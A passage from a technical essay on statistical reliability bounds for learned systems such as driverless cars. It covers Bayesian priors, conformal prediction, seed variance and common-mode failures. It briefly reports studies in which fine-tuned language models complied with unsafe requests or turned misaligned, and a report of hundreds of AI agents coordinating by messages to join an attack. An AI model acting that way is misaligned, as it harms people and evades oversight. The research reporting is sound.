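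By Zhao and colleagues' formula, a single fatality raises the total distance the company needs from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. They assume that no car can have a fatality rate below 10^-15 per mile, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. After a fatality, the worst prior moves the 0.9 probability down to that limit, where a fatality would be extremely unlikely, so the fatality counts heavily against the car being good. With a flat prior, one fatality only raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million. Much of the increase under the worst prior depends on the limit, which nobody can measure. If it were 10^-12, the total would be about 920 million miles.

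The method also shows how quickly a clean record can reduce the effect of a small doubt on the predictive probability. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the braking function fails at most once in a million demands, but specifies nothing else about its failure rate. Before any tests, the bound from Bishop and colleagues is about 1%, but its worst case is a function that always fails, which would fail its first test. After n clean demands, the worst case is a failure rate of roughly 1/n, which is low enough that the tests could have missed it but still high enough to raise the bound. The bound falls to 4.7 × 10^-6 after 1,000 clean demands and to 1.4 × 10^-6 after 10,000.

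### Where a credence of 0.9 could come from

The saving of 200 million miles depends entirely on the 0.9. At 0.8, the company would need 144 million miles instead of 69 million.

One source of confidence in a new product is the developer's record. If the developer's last n products all succeeded, an assessor with no other knowledge has a credence of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that the next one will too, which is 0.9 after eight successes. But success here means at most 1.09 × 10^-10 fatalities per mile, and showing that even one earlier product met that standard would take about 27 billion miles without a fatality.

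Zhao and colleagues instead rely mainly on the car's architecture, which can include a separate safety system, without machine learning, that stops the car when something goes wrong. Such a system may be simple enough for conventional verification, and engineers may know how often similar verified systems turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This works best for hazards that a simple device can detect. If the safety system depends on the learned network to locate pedestrians, it can work perfectly and still not stop for one that the network missed. Retraining the network can also change which errors the safety system has to catch.

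Simulated driving can add support, within the limits of what simulation can show about real roads. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods for eliciting expert judgements, but note that the evidence may not determine a single correct credence. If several values are defensible, they advise checking whether the conclusion depends on which one is used, as it does in the driving example.

### A new city or a new version

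Suppose the cars have driven 69 million clean miles in city A, and the company now wants to operate in city B. Zhao and colleagues treat this in the same way as replacing software version A with version B. The assessor still has a credence of 0.9 that A met the goal before its road tests, and adds a credence that B's fatality rate is no higher than A's. How many clean miles B needs depends strongly on that second credence:

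| Credence that B is no worse than A | Clean miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 0.99 | about 19 million |
| 0.8 | about 177 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the last figure as around 170 million. It is surprisingly high, because an assessor who ignored A and had a credence of 0.9 that B itself met the goal would need only 69 million miles. But the assessor has expressed that credence only about A. With a credence of 0.8 that B is no worse, the worst prior has three points:

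| Prior weight | Fatality rate in A | Fatality rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.09 × 10^-10 | 1.09 × 10^-10 |
| 0.1 | just above 1.09 × 10^-8 | just above 1.09 × 10^-8 |
| 0.2 | 10^-15 | just above 1.09 × 10^-8 |

Failure-free miles in A are evidence against the system performing badly in both cities, but not against it performing almost perfectly in A and badly in B. The 69 million miles in A therefore reduce the number needed in B by only about 17 million.

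Driving much further in A can make B harder to accept. The mileage required in B falls to 161 million after 358 million clean miles in A, then rises to 258 million after 10 billion. At the company's goal of 1.09 × 10^-10 fatalities per mile, A would average one fatality every 9.2 billion miles, so 10 billion clean miles suggest that A is better than the goal. Under the worst prior, A is that good only if B is bad. With a credence of 0.99, B needs no testing if A has between about 93 million and 14 billion clean miles, but needs some if A has more than that.

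The assessor's two stated credences do not rule out that A can be nearly perfect only if B is dangerous. Hardly anyone would believe this, and a further belief can exclude it. Suppose the assessor can also defend a limit on the shift, for example that B's rate is at most ten times A's. B's rate can then be worse than that of human drivers only if A's rate is above 1.09 × 10^-9, and a car with a rate that high would have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of driving 10 billion clean miles in A.

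Companies retrain learned systems often, so they face this calculation repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues object to relying on a downward trend in how often safety drivers take over, because drivers sometimes intervene needlessly, sometimes overlook danger, and may pay less attention as the car improves. Even a real trend over many updates does not show that the latest update was an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about repairs, noting that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do.

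### Could the failure rate be exactly zero?

Under the flat prior, the chance of survival tends to zero as the future period gets longer. It does not tend to zero if the prior gives a nonzero probability to the system having no faults. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 70% sure that a reactor protection system is fault-free. For this assessor, the chance that the system never fails is at least 70%, however many demands it handles.

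Tests without failures can raise this probability of perfection. If a faulty version would fail once in 10,000 demands, 30,000 demands without a failure raise it from 70% to about 98%. The same tests would do almost nothing to rule out a fault that causes a failure once in a billion demands, but such a fault also matters much less.

For a short program with a precise specification, a proof could justify the initial 70%. Like a guarantee based on a world model, the proof would depend on an accurate formal description. Littlewood and Strigini add that if the proof is faulty, the assessor has no information about how bad the system is. In 1993 they thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they did not yet know of a problem for which proofs did so.

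The argument is much harder to make for a learned component. Salako and Zhao say that driving software cannot be expected to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. Salako and Muhammad assume that a classifier's failure probability has a lower limit above zero. They cite an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors. Some images are also ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would get some of them wrong. A frozen network could still, by luck, never fail in the situations it meets. But to prove this, engineers would need a specification of exactly which arrays of pixels show an obstacle, and with such a specification they might not need the network.

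### When the tests may be related

All these calculations assume that failures are independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt this. Their model has one probability that a test fails and another that a test fails if the previous one did. Failures cluster if the second probability is higher than the first.

In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a failure probability of 10^-4 then has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, so a long clean record is almost no evidence against a failure probability that high. Salako and Zhao calculated 99% upper bounds on the failure probability after 100,000 clean tests, for a system that cannot be perfect. The bound was 4.7 × 10^-5 for an assessor who assumed that test results were independent, and 0.1, about 2,000 times as high, for one who doubted it.

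With such doubts, credence in the system can rise at first and then fall as the clean record grows. A simpler example, with a faulty test rig instead of clustered failures, shows how:

| Possibility | Prior weight | Credence after 100,000 clean tests | After 1 million | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate 10^-6, sound tests | 90% | 98.8% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Failure rate 10^-4, sound tests | 9% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
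| Bad system, and the test rig never registers a failure | 1% | 1.2% | 3% | 99.6% |

A system with a failure rate of 10^-6 per test should fail about ten times in 10 million tests. If it never does, a broken test rig becomes the better explanation. This resembles the paradox of the two cities, partly because the worst prior again puts the good system exactly at its limit, although its true rate could be much lower. If the assessor gives some credence to the system being perfect, a long clean record no longer counts against it, but doubt about whether tests are independent still limits how far credence can rise. Someone who is 70% sure that the system is perfect and 5% sure that failures cluster can never be guaranteed more than about 93% credence.

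Surprisingly, a few isolated failures can help build confidence in a system's reliability, because they show that the first test's result does not determine all the others and that the test rig can detect a failure. In Salako and Zhao's model, confidence can then approach certainty, but this takes far more tests than would be needed if there were no failures and the tests were known to be independent.

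Engineers can look for evidence that would rule out the bad explanations for a failure-free record. They could, for instance, plant known failures among the test recordings and check that the rig reports them.

### When the record omits the kind of failure

A log may record that a braking monitor made an error but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. In work from August 2026, Salako and Muhammad asked how much this missing detail matters. Their assessor is 90% sure that the monitor makes at most 1.09 errors in 10 billion decisions. If the log contains no errors, the missing detail makes no difference.

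After one error, the level of detail in the log can matter a great deal. Suppose the monitor makes an error after about 9 × 10^11 correct decisions. With the coarse log, the assessor needs about 10^10 further correct decisions to regain the earlier credence. If the log also shows the kind of error, the assessor needs about 10^13.

Knowing which kind of error occurred leads to the more cautious answer because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two kinds. If a good monitor would almost never miss a danger, a single miss is strong evidence that this monitor isn't good. An assessor who knows only that some error occurred can't draw this conclusion. The figure of 10^13 assumes that each kind of error has a probability of at least 10^-15. If the assessor sets a lower limit only on their combined probability, one error reduces the guaranteed credence to zero, and no amount of later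 success restores it.

Even the worst prior for a record that doesn't separate misses from false alarms can therefore give a result that is too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad solve this by calculating the result for every possible division of the recorded errors into the two kinds and using the worst. Recording the kind of each error in the first place is probably easier, but once there has been an error, the results still depend on lower limits that no practical test could verify.

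### Extending use in stages

A company can put its cars on the road in stages. It starts with limited use, and each period of safe operation supports a conservative prediction for the next, larger stage. Salako and Muhammad describe this proposal, which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini published in 2022 under the name "confidence bootstrapping".

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived a formula for the lowest chance of surviving a given number of future demands after a clean record. It allows a rough calculation for the driving example, with a credence of 0.9 in the company's goal and one million clean miles so far:

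| Further miles | Chance of no fatality, flat prior | Lowest chance of no fatality, credence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 91% | 99.6% |
| 1 million | 50% | 97.4% |
| 10 million | 9% | 92.6% |

A company that accepts a 3% risk of a fatality at each stage could therefore double its total mileage six times, to 64 million miles, as long as no fatality occurs. The next doubling would carry a risk of about 3.3%, because even cars that exactly meet the goal have a small risk per mile, which adds up over longer stages. To stay within 3%, the company would have to increase its total more slowly from then on. With a flat prior, it could add only about 3% to its total at each stage for the same risk.

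To predict the chance of surviving another million miles, the assessor has to find a new worst prior. The worst prior for the claim of human-level safety put the 0.1 of doubt just above 1.09 × 10^-8 fatalities per mile, but the worst prior for this prediction puts it at about 7 × 10^-7. Keeping the old prior would give a fatality risk of about 0.1% instead of 2.6%. Zhao and colleagues warn against this mistake, which always makes the estimated risk too low.

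The doubling schedule also assumes that the cars, the software and the driving conditions stay the same from one stage to the next. If the company adds a city or retrains the network, the assessor must judge how likely it is that the new conditions or version are no worse than the old.

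## Is the chance taken over training or over inputs?

When a company retrains its network, the result depends partly on chance. The training data are a sample, and a random seed (the number that starts a random-number generator) usually determines the order of the examples and some or all of the initial weights. A failure probability can therefore be an average over training runs as well as over demands.

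Suppose two factories each claim that their braking networks fail with probability 10^-6. In factory A, every network fails on one demand in a million. In factory B, one network in a million fails on every demand and the others never fail. If fail_T(x) is 1 when the network from training run T fails in situation x, that network's failure probability is

p_T = Σₓ P(x) · fail_T(x)

The average of p_T over all training runs is 10^-6 in both factories, and also in a factory C, where one network in a thousand fails once in a thousand demands.

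| Factory | Networks that can fail | Their failure rate | Chance that a buyer sees a failure in 1,000 demands | Tests for a 95% chance of exposing such a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 3 million |
| B | 1 in a million | every demand | 0.0001% | 1 |
| C | 1 in a thousand | 1 in a thousand | 0.06% | 3,000 |

Factory B can make its products practically perfect by testing each network once. Factory A gains nothing from sorting its networks, because they are all equally good. If a maker copies one network into every car, all its customers depend on the result of a single training run.

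### From one network to every network

The rule of three is a test-set bound. The network is fixed, and only the test cases are random. Pai uses a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which also works when the network makes some errors:

P(|true error rate − error rate in the test| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Pai's sign detector may miss up to 12.4% of images, and Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% in testing. With a tolerance ε of 1.2 percentage points, about half that gap, and a 0.1% chance of a larger discrepancy, the formula gives a sample size of 26,393 independent images. The 0.1% is the chance of drawing misleading test images, not the detector's failure rate.

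For a tolerance of 10^-6 at 95% confidence, the same formula requires 1.8 trillion images. The rule of three needs only 3 million because it uses the fact that there were no failures. Hoeffding's inequality allows for results that vary as much as coin tosses.

Both bounds assume that the developers did not use the test to choose the network. Suppose they train 20 networks, run them all on the same 3 million demands and sell one that never fails in the test. Each bad network has up to a 5% chance of passing, so if all 20 are bad and fail on different demands, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. To keep the total chance at 5%, the developers have to test each network on 6 million demands, which reduces its chance of passing to 0.25%.

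Training also chooses a network by its results on data, but from far more than 20 candidates. A PAC bound (for "probably approximately correct") covers all of them at once. "Probably" refers to the draw of the training data and "approximately" to the error rate over inputs. In the general form that Kaindl and Kramer give, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the class H satisfies

true error(h) ≤ training error(h) + f(H, D, δ)

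where D is the training data. In the simplest case, H contains N networks, and the bound for any network that makes no errors on n independent training examples is

true error ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n

With N = 20 and δ = 5%, this gives the 6 million demands again. A small network with a million weights, each stored in 8 bits, is one of 2^8,000,000 possible networks, so ln N is about 5.5 million and a bound of 10^-6 requires 5.5 trillion training examples. But the bound then applies to whichever network the seed produces. Kaindl and Kramer conceded in 2020 that traditional bounds of this kind do not work for deep networks, and that newer ones were still off by orders of magnitude.

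PAC-Bayes bounds can be much tighter, but they concern an average over networks. The developers choose a probability distribution π over networks before they see the data, and a second distribution ρ after training. If the networks that ρ can produce make no errors on the n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data,

average true error over ρ ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n / δ)) / n

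where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If ρ is a single network and π gives N networks equal weight, KL is ln N, so the result is almost the same as the PAC bound. But suppose one in a million of the networks under π fits all the data, and ρ chooses among those. Then KL is ln(10^6), or about 14, and 26 million training examples are enough for a bound of 10^-6.

That bound would hold for a car that drew a new network from ρ for every demand. A car with one fixed network might fail more often, because an average of 10^-6 allows one network in ten to fail at ten times that rate, or one in a thousand to fail once in a thousand demands, as in factory C. Some versions of the theory do bound the error of a single network drawn from ρ, but their confidence level then also covers the random choice of network.

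### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range of answers instead of one. Suppose the braking network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and the engineers want a range that contains the true distance 90% of the time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version, split conformal prediction:

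1. Train the network on one part of the data.
2. Run it on n further examples, the calibration set, and record how far each estimate is from the true distance.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and pick the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted share of misses.
4. For each new image, report the network's estimate plus or minus that error.

With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 10%, the engineers pick the 901st smallest error. If that error is 3 metres and the network estimates 40 metres, the reported range is 37 to 43 metres. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 errors. The range therefore has at least a 901/1,001 (90.01%) chance of containing the true distance, however accurate or inaccurate the network is.

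This is a marginal guarantee, which means that it averages over several sources of randomness at once. The network is fixed, but the 90% averages over calibration sets as well as over new images. Each calibration set gives its own coverage, the share of new images whose range contains the true distance. To find how much coverage varies, replace each calibration error with the share of all possible errors that are smaller. If there are no ties, this gives 1,000 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 901st smallest is the coverage, and it has a Beta(901, 100) distribution with a standard deviation of

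√(901 · 100 / (1,001² · 1,002)) ≈ 0.0095

About 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%, and nearly half give less than the promised 90%. Engineers who want at least 90% coverage from 95% of calibration sets can set the threshold at the 916th smallest error instead of the 901st. Statisticians call this guarantee training-conditional because they count the calibration set as training data.

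If α is 10^-6, the method needs at least 999,999 calibration examples. With fewer, the formula picks a position beyond the end of the list, and the guarantee holds only if the reported range is infinitely wide. With exactly 999,999, the method uses the largest error in the set, so a single estimate that is off by 60 metres makes every range 120 metres wide. At that size, 37% of calibration sets still give a miss rate above 10^-6. To reduce that share to 5%, the engineers need about 3 million examples, the same number as under the rule of three.

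### The guarantee for a single input

Barber and colleagues illustrate the other average, the one over test cases, with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges may be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. A training-conditional guarantee does not rule this out because, as *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) points out, it still averages over test cases.

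An input-conditional guarantee would mean 95% coverage for each patient's exact characteristics. Barber and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution. If characteristics vary continuously, a method that did would have to give ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient. This is because, without further assumptions, outcomes could change abruptly at a patient's exact characteristics, and a finite sample almost never includes another patient who shares them.

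Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, the same coverage in every group that makes up at least a share s of the population. To limit the miss rate to α in each of these groups, one can run the ordinary method with a permitted miss rate of α · s. Getting 95% coverage in every group of at least a tenth of the population this way means 99.5% coverage overall. They proved that no method can do essentially better if it must work for all distributions and all such groups. A miss rate limit of 10^-6 for every group with at least 1% of demands would mean a limit of 10^-8 overall, which takes at least 99,999,999 calibration examples. Engineers can do better if they care only about a limited collection of groups, as with multicalibration.

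### Calibration for a known shift

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to deployment distributions that differ from the calibration data. It weights each calibration error by the density ratio of its input. As with importance weighting, only the input distribution may shift, and the engineers must know the ratio or estimate it accurately from many unlabelled inputs.

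Tibshirani and colleagues tested conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, which they split at random 5,000 times. With a target of 90%, the ordinary method covered 90.2% of unshifted test cases but only 82.2% after an artificial shift. Weighting with the exact density ratios raised coverage after the shift to 90.8%, although it varied more from one split to the next.

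A rare group that becomes more common is harder to handle. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group grows from about 0.05% of inputs to 1%, so the density ratio is about 21 for that group and 0.99 for everything else. A bound that allows for the highest ratio treats the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller. At a level of 10^-6, Tibshirani and colleagues' formula needs about 21 million calibration examples to give a finite range for an input from this group. If the group were missing from the calibration data, as snow was from the carmaker's tests, the ratio would be infinite and the guarantee would not apply.

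### Equal test scores, different networks

These methods correct for a shift that engineers can describe. Under an unexpected shift, the failure rate can also depend on which training run produced the network. D'Amour, Heller and many colleagues at Google drew attention to this in their 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

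One of their examples is a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 per day and D is 2 days. Early case counts fit both pairs of values equally well, but the first pair gives a peak with about 30% of the population infected, and the second gives a peak under 5%.

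For image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in random seed. They also fine-tuned (further trained) a larger pre-trained network, BiT, 30 times, varying the seed and how they set the new initial weights. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets, in percentage points. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

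| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ImageNet) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The seed mattered a lot for pixelated images and little for images with altered brightness. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on altered ones, so developers could not have relied on the best test score to find the most robust network. Two ResNet-50 networks with nearly equal accuracy gave different answers for 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

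If a shift hurts every training run equally, the cause probably lies in the data or the task, and retraining with a new seed won't help. If the runs differ, the same process can produce a better network, but finding it requires testing under the shifted conditions.

### Newer evidence from language models

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found the same pattern in a language model that transcribes speech. They fine-tuned it six times from identical initial weights, using different random seeds, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. On held-out audiobooks, the share of words it got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed with the best audiobook score did worst.

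Testing one network doesn't reveal this variation. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate in another test set, error rates across the six seeds spanned 4.68 points, while the usual 95% interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. With 960 hours of more varied training data, including harder recordings, the seed mattered more than a deliberate design change in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. The experiment covers one family of models, in English, and Ginjala and colleagues warn that six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

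The seed can also affect safety scores. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small language models on harmless instructions and then gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% or 82% of them, depending on the seed. Some of that difference may come from the random sampling of answers rather than from training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that, in its own fine-tuning experiments, the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report.

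In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models to write insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They used two seeds per model and found a statistically significant effect with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three others. This doesn't prove the effect differed between seeds in those three models, since an effect can narrowly miss significance. For Llama-3.1-70B, the alignment score fell by a nonsignificant 0.99 points out of ten with one seed and by a significant 2.06 points with the other.

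Initial training from scratch looks more stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of language models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that training was generally very consistent across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 between runs. But an average loss can hide differences in rare behaviour, as the audiobook scores did. These models are also tiny by current standards, and repeating the full training of a leading model would be extremely expensive.

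### A buyer, a regulator and a user

Someone who buys one model needs a bound for that exact version. A test-set bound provides this if the test cases come from the buyer's kind of use and played no part in choosing the model. A training-conditional conformal guarantee can also work if the buyer can use prediction ranges. An average over training runs is much less useful, because the buyer can't tell whether this model came from a good run.

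A regulator who approves a training process needs to know how p_T varies between runs. Five good runs rule out, at 95% confidence, only processes in which more than 45% of runs go wrong. The maker would need more than 300 runs, each followed by about 3 million tests without a failure, to show that fewer than 1% of runs produce a network with a failure rate above 10^-6. Testing each network before release takes far less work. Approving the process becomes attractive when a company retrains too often to test every network, or fine-tunes a separate model for every customer.

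The regulator also has to check which networks the average includes. Suppose each network a factory trains fails on average once in 400,000 demands, and the factory scraps any that fail during a test of 400,000 demands. About 37% pass. The chance that a newly trained network passes and then fails its first demand in use is 0.37 × 2.5 × 10^-6, or just under 10^-6. The factory could advertise that figure, although every network it sells fails on average 2.5 times in a million demands.

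None of these guarantees gives the probability that the answer to a particular input is wrong. A user can look up the failure rate for a group of similar inputs, or run the input through a second, separately trained network. At least one network is wrong if their answers are incompatible, but both may be wrong even if they agree.

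## What changes when many copies run the same model?

A carmaker installs the same network in every car it sells. Suppose a million of these cars are on the road at any time, and each has a 10^-6 chance of failing in any given hour. On average, one car fails every hour. If the failures are independent, 37% of hours pass without a failure, and the worst hour in 114 years would most likely have nine. If all the cars instead respond to the same trigger, no car fails in 999,999 hours out of a million, and all million fail together in the remaining hour, about once in 114 years.

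Each driver faces the same risk in both fleets, but a million crashes in an hour would overwhelm hospitals that could probably cope with nine.

Engineers call the failure of several units from one shared cause a common-mode failure. Such failures are hard to anticipate. The fleet with independent failures would have about 8,800 in its first year, while the fleet with the shared trigger would have a 99% chance of having none. The maker of the second fleet might well conclude that it was the safer one.

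### The beta-factor model

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. The beta-factor model describes the middle by dividing each unit's failures into separate ones and shared ones. If a unit fails at rate λ and a fraction β of its failures have a cause that hits every unit, then

rate of shared failures = β · λ

rate of separate failures = (1 − β) · λ

For the million cars, this gives:

| | Independent | 10% shared | All shared |
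|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per hour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hours without a failure | 37% | 41% | 99.9999% |
| Average time between fleet-wide failures | practically unlimited | 1,141 years | 114 years |
| Chance of a fleet-wide failure in ten years | practically 0 | 0.9% | 8.4% |

If β is 10%, the maker would count about 79,000 separate failures in ten years but would probably never see a shared one, so it could not tell from its records whether β was 10% or zero.

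Engineers also use the model for redundant parts. Suppose three computers in one car vote on whether to brake, each fails with probability p = 10^-3 per demand, and the vote goes wrong if at least two of them fail. Then

P(vote goes wrong) ≈ β · p + 3 · ((1 − β) · p)²

With β at zero, the failure probability is 3 × 10^-6. With β at 10%, it is about 10^-4, so the two extra computers make the car only ten times as reliable as one computer would. In this model, redundancy reduces the failure probability by at most a factor of about 1/β.

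Tunctürk and colleagues applied a version of the model to three language models that vote on chemical hazards. They defined the shared fraction as a fraction of the best model's failures, which were very rare, so raising it from 0 to 100% only moved the top of the range for the voting system's failure probability from 6.2% to 7.2%. The program that counts the votes mattered more, since every answer passes through it. If it failed on 5% of demands, voting would have no clear advantage even over the second-best model alone. The one vote that went wrong in their experiment also involved the counting rule. A server error had removed one model's answer, and the rule then accepted a hazard statement only if both remaining models reported it.

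In the beta-factor model, a failure affects either one unit or all of them. This is crude, because a real shared cause might stop only the cars in one city or those with one version of the software.

### How copies come to fail together

Cars running the same model can fail together when they encounter the same conditions. If they film unrelated scenes, their failures are unrelated too, even though their weights are identical. Suppose dense fog covers a city in one hour out of 10,000, and 0.5% of the cars there fail in such an hour. The fog adds only 5 × 10^-7 to each car's average failure probability per hour, but if 10,000 cars are driving in the city, about 50 of them fail in the hour of fog. If failures occurred at the same average rate but independently, the city would have one every 200 hours on average.

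On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that some answers were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A test of a single car would not reveal this problem, because it arose from many cars sharing the same support staff as well as the same software. For example, if staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive, 600 cars are waiting after an hour, and the last of them will wait half an hour.

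A software update can bring the same fault to every car overnight. The maker can limit the damage by updating 1% of the fleet first. If those 10,000 cars each drive for an hour without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 × 10^-4 per hour. This trial is enough to catch a gross error before it reaches the other cars, but not a fault with a rare trigger.

Copies can also influence one another directly, so a rare failure can spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined one attack, and that the agents had been exchanging messages.

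### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One defence is to combine systems built by different people. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such systems fail independently. The question mattered in practice because the Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

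Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, all 27 ran on the same million random test cases. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases.

At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the cases. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would give about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed.

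These counts also show how much voting would have helped. A randomly chosen program failed on about 700 cases in a million. In a randomly chosen group of three, at least two failed on about 37 in a million, so a majority vote would have been 19 times as reliable as one program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been more than 600 times as reliable.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others, so the students' inexperience probably doesn't explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson concluded that diverse programs may be less reliable than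 predicted by a calculation that assumes they fail independently, though not that such programs are useless.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Some inputs are harder than others, and hard inputs defeat many programmers. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how much this matters. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

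P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The two programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare them to two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, not the 25% expected if they were independent.

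The effect can be much larger for rare failures. In one invented example, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause one program in ten to fail. The average failure probability is 2 × 10^-4. Two programs fail together about 6 times in a million, roughly 150 times as often as independence predicts. Getting the failure probability of a majority vote below 10^-9 takes 17 programs, instead of the 5 needed if failures were independent. If an input causes more than half of all programs to fail, adding programs makes a wrong vote on that input more likely.

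For learned systems, θ(x) could be the share of training runs whose network fails in situation x. With identical copies, θ(x) is always 0 or 1, so two copies that see the same situation fail together exactly as often as one copy fails.

The formula describes pairs chosen at random. A particular pair can fail together less often than independent programs would, if one program's failures never overlap with the other's. But an engineer who claims this has to show it. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that research has found no simple way to limit the correlation in advance, and concludes that the pair has to be assessed as a whole.

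A test without failures can even raise the estimate of the pair's failure probability. In one of their examples, the assessor already knows that channel A of a protection system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and channel B on 1 in 2,000. The system fails only if both do. Before testing, the assessor considers every possible amount of overlap equally likely, so the median estimate of the system's failure probability is 0.00025. In 10,000 demands, A should fail about 10 times and B about 5. If neither fails at all, the median rises to 0.00042. That result is unlikely in any case, but it is less unlikely if B's failures mostly coincide with A's, because then fewer demands cause either channel to fail.

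When failures are common, experiments can refute the assumption that programs fail independently, but they can't confirm it when failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If their failures are independent, a majority vote fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the vote's chance of failing in a given hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Suppose the programs each fail with probability 10^-5 per hour and fail together with probability 10^-7, about a thousand times as often as independence predicts. A test lasting 100 years would still have more than a 90% chance of showing no joint failure.

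### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Companies now often combine language models from different developers, hoping that the models will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In another collection, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

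Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. They ran 38 models on ten benchmarks, five times each, and compared the agreement within each of the 703 pairs with the agreement expected from the pair's own error rates and the other models' wrong answers. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

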